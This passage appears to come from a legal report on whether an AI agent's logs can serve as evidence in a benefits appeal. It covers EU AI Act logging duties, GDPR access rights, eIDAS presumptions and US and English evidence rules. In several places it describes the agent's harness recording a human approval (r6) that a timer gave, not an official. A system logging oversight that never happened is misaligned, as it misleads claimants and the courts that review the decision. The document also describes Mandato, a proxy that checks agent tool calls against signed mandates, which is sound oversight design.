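The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. Helping someone contest a decision isn't one of these purposes, so a log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without containing the register's reply of 1,900 euros. The article prescribes specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely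 by their faces or other biometric features. Those systems' logs must identify the people who verified each result, which is the information missing from r6.

None of the three provisions mentions hashes, signatures or any other protection against tampering. Article 15 of the Act requires resilience against attacks by unauthorised third parties, but an office that edits its own records isn't a third party. On the text alone, an ordinary database that the office can rewrite would comply.

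Sellers and designers of logging tools often suggest that the law requires more than it does. *Mandato*, the proposal for signed mandates for agents, holds that the "decisive property" for Article 12 is that a log's completeness and integrity can be demonstrated. The article doesn't require this, though it is a reasonable goal for a designer. In a paper on the website of NASS, the association of US secretaries of state, Jacob Dale of the signature company Docusign calls a durable audit trail "a legal necessity". Dale also urges the states to start requiring tamper-evident logs for high-risk filings, which suggests they don't yet.

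The six months under Article 26(6) would have run from 3 March to 3 September, so the office would still have had to hold the records when the claimant appealed on 20 May, but perhaps not when the tribunal heard the case. The European Commission's *Article 26* also says that the period must suit the system's purpose. An office would struggle to justify deleting records that a claimant could still need for an appeal. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

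The words "under their control" leave a larger gap, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the provider's duty has the same limit. If the office's harness runs on a supplier's computers, the office may have few logs to keep. The supplier must keep them if it is the system's provider, but a company that only hosts a monitoring dashboard may have no duty under either article. The office's contract should therefore specify who keeps which records and for how long.

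### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

These duties did not apply on 3 March 2026 and still don't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

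The rent agent may be exempt from these duties for even longer. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It covers a type and model of system, so if a supplier puts one copy into service before December 2027, an identical copy that an office buys in 2028 is also exempt. Suppliers often replace the AI model inside an agent, and lawyers will probably argue about whether this is a significant change of design.

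An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*. Under the AI Act, operators are presumed to comply if they follow European harmonised standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Following an ISO standard doesn't by itself give them that presumption. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so one that recommended hash chains would give operators a convenient way to comply with Article 12 without making hash chains compulsory. The Article 12 duty hasn't begun, so a vendor that calls its log "compliant with Article 12" today is relying on its own reading of that duty.

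### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when a decision rests on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office could do this by writing that an agent compared the registered income with the limit and an official approved the result. Article 86 wouldn't require the office to hand over the eight records or the bundle.

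The claimant probably can't rely on Article 86, because ComplexDiscovery reports that it began to apply on 2 August 2026, five months after the decision. For later decisions, the exemption for older systems may still prevent a claim, because it covers the Act generally, apart from the list of banned practices. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk also don't apply until December 2027, which gives an operator another argument for refusing a request under Article 86.

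Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent right in the GDPR. The GDPR is much more useful to the claimant, and it was fully in force on 3 March.

### What the GDPR lets the claimant see

Article 15(3) of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. For the claimant, this includes the 1,900 euros in r3 and the finding in r4 that the claimant is over the limit. The right covers data rather than the records themselves, but in case C-487/21 (2023), the CJEU held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and can include extracts from documents or databases if the person needs them to exercise their rights. A claimant who has to check whether r3 leads to R8 needs the exact wording of r3, because a summary or paraphrase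 has a different hash.

No provision mentions inclusion proofs or log receipts, but a claimant can argue for access to some of them. The EDPB's guidance suggests that the commitment to the claimant's income is personal data while the office has the salt. If so, the claimant can ask for a copy of the commitment, which is intelligible only with the salt. This argument is untested, and it is harder to extend to hashes that depend on other people's records. An office can avoid the dispute by including the bundle in its reply.

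When software alone takes a significant decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the CJEU explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained the assessment properly, and she then had to ask another court to enforce the ruling.

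That second court, in Vienna, appointed an expert to specify what the company should disclose. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, the value the woman was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the company's answers against them. The court thought that no one could verify the explanation with anything less.

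The CJEU's ruling emphasizes understanding more than verification. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Sending only an algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to CMS, a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy the duty either. An operator therefore can't meet this duty by sending a raw agent log, even an anchored one.

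In the rent case, a good explanation takes two sentences: The register listed the claimant's monthly income as 1,900 euros, above the limit of 1,600. At 1,600 or less, the rent payments would have continued. From this, the claimant can see at once that the figure to dispute is the income. Working that out from eight records and a list of hashes would take much longer.

Anchored records can help show what was "actually applied". If the office later gives an explanation that doesn't fit its March records, the lawyer can confront it with them. The office may object that the harness's code is a trade secret. The CJEU then requires it to show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the claimant may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

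### The right to contest and the importance of r6

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, significant decisions based solely on automated processing are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on legal authorisation, in which case the authorising law sets the safeguards.

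The false approval in r6 could therefore also deprive the claimant of the protection of Article 22 and the right to information about the decision's logic. Both apply if a timer marked the case as approved, because software then took the decision alone, but they may not apply if an official really reviewed the case. The office thus has a legal incentive, as well as a practical one, to record approvals that nobody gave. The lawyer should ask the tribunal to settle who approved the decision before it rules on what the office must explain.

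The EU may still amend Article 22 as part of its pending changes to the GDPR. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the civil rights network EDRi welcomed signs that member states had dropped the European Commission's proposed changes to this article from a draft in early 2026.

Britain has already changed its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A timer clearly doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, and an official clicking "approve" without opening the case probably doesn't either, but the government can make regulations on what counts in particular situations. The Act permits automated decisions more widely than EU law does, but a person subject to a significant one must be able to learn about it, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest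 it. A British claimant may be better off in this respect, because these safeguards don't depend on the separate law that authorises the decision. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, gives 5 February 2026 as the starting date and notes that the rules aren't retroactive. They would have covered a British decision on 3 March.

| Right | What the person can demand | The log itself | Its proofs |
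|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(3) | A copy of their personal data | Extracts, where needed | Arguable for their own commitments and salts |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention and a chance to contest | No | No |
| UK rules of 2025 | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest | No | No |

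The claimant can also stop the office from destroying evidence. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. The lawyer should send such a request with the appeal on 20 May, naming the eight records, their salts and the bundle. If the office destroyed the income salt after receiving the request, it would struggle to justify this as protecting the claimant's privacy.

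Public bodies may be able to obtain more than the claimant can. Under the amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents kept under the Act if they need them for their work. They ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, which must request the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. Once the logging duties apply, an equality body investigating the benefits office could probably obtain the logs this way, but it couldn't demand a log receipt that the office had never obtained.

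### What eIDAS presumes

Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a court must presume certain facts about evidence from a "qualified" service. A national authority grants a provider qualified status after an audit and lists the provider in a public trusted list. The other side must provide evidence to rebut the presumption.

| Qualified service | What the court presumes |
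|---|---|
| Timestamp (Article 41) | The date and time are accurate, and the data they are attached to are intact |
| Seal, an organisation's equivalent of a signature (Article 35) | The data are intact and come from the organisation named |
| Electronic ledger (Article 45k) | The records are intact and in a unique, accurate chronological order |

The EU added ledgers to this list in 2024. A qualified ledger must establish where its records came from, keep them in a unique sequence and make any later change immediately detectable. A well-run transparency log does much of this, but it counts as a qualified ledger only if qualified providers create and manage it.

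Sigstore isn't a qualified provider, so a Rekor entry gets none of these presumptions, however good its inclusion proof is. The entry is still admissible, since eIDAS bars courts from rejecting a timestamp or ledger merely because it is electronic or lacks qualified status. But the office has to persuade the tribunal that the entry is reliable, probably with an expert who can explain Merkle trees. If R8 has a qualified timestamp, the office can rely on the presumption, and the claimant has to find an expert to rebut it.

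A qualified authority's timestamp gets the presumption and a witnessed log entry doesn't, although a single authority could backdate more easily. An office that wants both the presumption and the stronger protection against backdating should log R8 and also send it to a qualified timestamp authority. Qualified authorities commonly use the RFC 3161 format, which Sigstore's tools already handle, so this needn't involve a new logging system.

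*Mandato* aims for qualified status from the start. It is named after the mandate in Italian law, under which one person acts on another's behalf. Someone with authority signs a mandate stating which tools an agent may use, with what limits and for how long. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate, without using an AI model, and then permits it, blocks it or holds it for a person to confirm. In the rent case, the mandate could let the agent query the register freely but require confirmation before it stops a payment. The official would see the clause requiring confirmation beside the payment the agent wanted to stop.

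The proxy records each decision in a hash chain and periodically timestamps a Merkle root over a batch. The basic version uses ordinary timestamps. The planned version adds qualified timestamps, and qualified signatures or seals on the mandates, all available from existing services. A more ambitious step is a service that issues sealed extracts of the log for use in court and might itself become qualified. In August 2026 that service was still under discussion with a partner, and the system was under construction, with no test results.

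Qualified status wouldn't protect records in the interval before the timestamp. *Mandato* acknowledges this and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

### American rules on authentication and hearsay

In American courts, a party offering a record must first authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence that it is what the party says it is. The party must then separately overcome any objection to using the record as proof of what it states.

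Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence let a party authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and authenticated "by a process of digital identification", which usually means comparing hashes. Under both rules, a qualified person must sign the certificate, and the other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

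If the rent case came before an American federal court, an engineer could copy the eight records from the office's database, hash both versions and certify under Rule 902(14) that they match. This would show that the court has a true copy of the records as they stood on the day of copying, perhaps in June, but not whether someone had edited them in May. The March anchor would reveal such an edit, because the engineer can also check whether the copy leads to R8. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could cover how the harness and the log produced their records. Neither rule requires an anchor, and the certificates would not prove that the claimant earned 1,900 euros.

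The hearsay rule generally bars a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so courts have held that purely machine-generated output isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, for example, a federal appeals court accepted coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. One of ComplexDiscovery's debating propositions is that the comfort this offers is "smaller than it sounds", and the rent case supports that view. Nobody at the office typed the time in r3, so the time is machine output. Software copied the income figure into r3 from the register, but the figure probably began as an assertion by an employer or by a clerk who entered it there.

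The office would therefore need an exception to the hearsay rule. Rule 803(6) admits records that an organisation makes routinely at about the time of the events, and a similar exception covers public records. The opponent can still defeat the Rule 803(6) exception by showing that the source of the information or the way the record was made indicates a lack of trustworthiness. Evidence that the harness drops repeat queries, or approves cases on a timer, could be enough. Dai and colleagues use "hearsay" in a different sense from American law, but their concern fits this test of trustworthiness well.

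The claimant can get the office's statements into evidence more easily, because a party's own statement isn't hearsay when its opponent uses it against that party. The claimant could therefore use an internal office note admitting the back-payment fault.

Under the version of proposed Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025, a party offering machine output that resembles expert opinion, without an expert, would have to show that the output meets the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The comparison of 1,900 with 1,600 in r4 hardly needs an expert, but an agent's estimate of somebody's income from bank statements might. The proposal was still unsettled at the end of August 2026, when ComplexDiscovery expected the rules committee to return to it in the autumn. ComplexDiscovery was also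 still waiting for the first court order that directly addresses how to authenticate an agent's log.

One of ComplexDiscovery's model essays argues that engineers decide what a log can prove long before a dispute, when they choose how much detail to record, how long to keep it and whether to store a text or only its hash. This applies in any country. A log that names an approver but not how long they had the case open can show that they approved the decision, but not how much attention they gave it. The mock examination that follows narrows the essay's claim from an accusation of bad faith to advice that lawyers ask how the log was designed. The claimant's lawyer should request the harness's logging settings and its rule for approvals along with r6. Most benefits appeals in the United States start before an administrative hearing officer who isn't bound by the federal rules, but the same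 request makes sense there.

### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party using computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the machine had worked. Parliament passed its repeal in 1999, which left the older common-law presumption in its place. In January 2025, after the Horizon scandal, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether criminal courts should keep applying the presumption. The call, which closed in April, didn't change the law or cover the tribunals that hear benefits appeals.

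Under the European presumptions, a qualified timestamp supports the claim that r3 hasn't changed since March. The English presumption supports the claim that the harness recorded the register's reply correctly, which an anchor can't prove. An office with both would have a presumption for each claim, and a claimant facing a faulty harness would have to find evidence of the fault in software the office controls.

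Before asking the tribunal to presume that its harness worked, the office should therefore disclose the harness's known faults and recent changes, along with the register's own account of the reply. It would help even more if the register put a qualified seal on each reply. If it had sealed a reply of 1,400 euros, the tribunal would presume that this reply was intact and came from the register, and the office would have to explain the 1,900 in r3.

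If the register held the wrong person's earnings, its seal on that figure would still be valid. The lawyer can then concede that r3 is authentic, avoid paying for an expert on hashes, and rely on the payslip. No rule described here prevents the tribunal from preferring a payslip to a well-preserved record. Article 16 of the GDPR also entitles the claimant to have both the register and the office correct inaccurate personal data.
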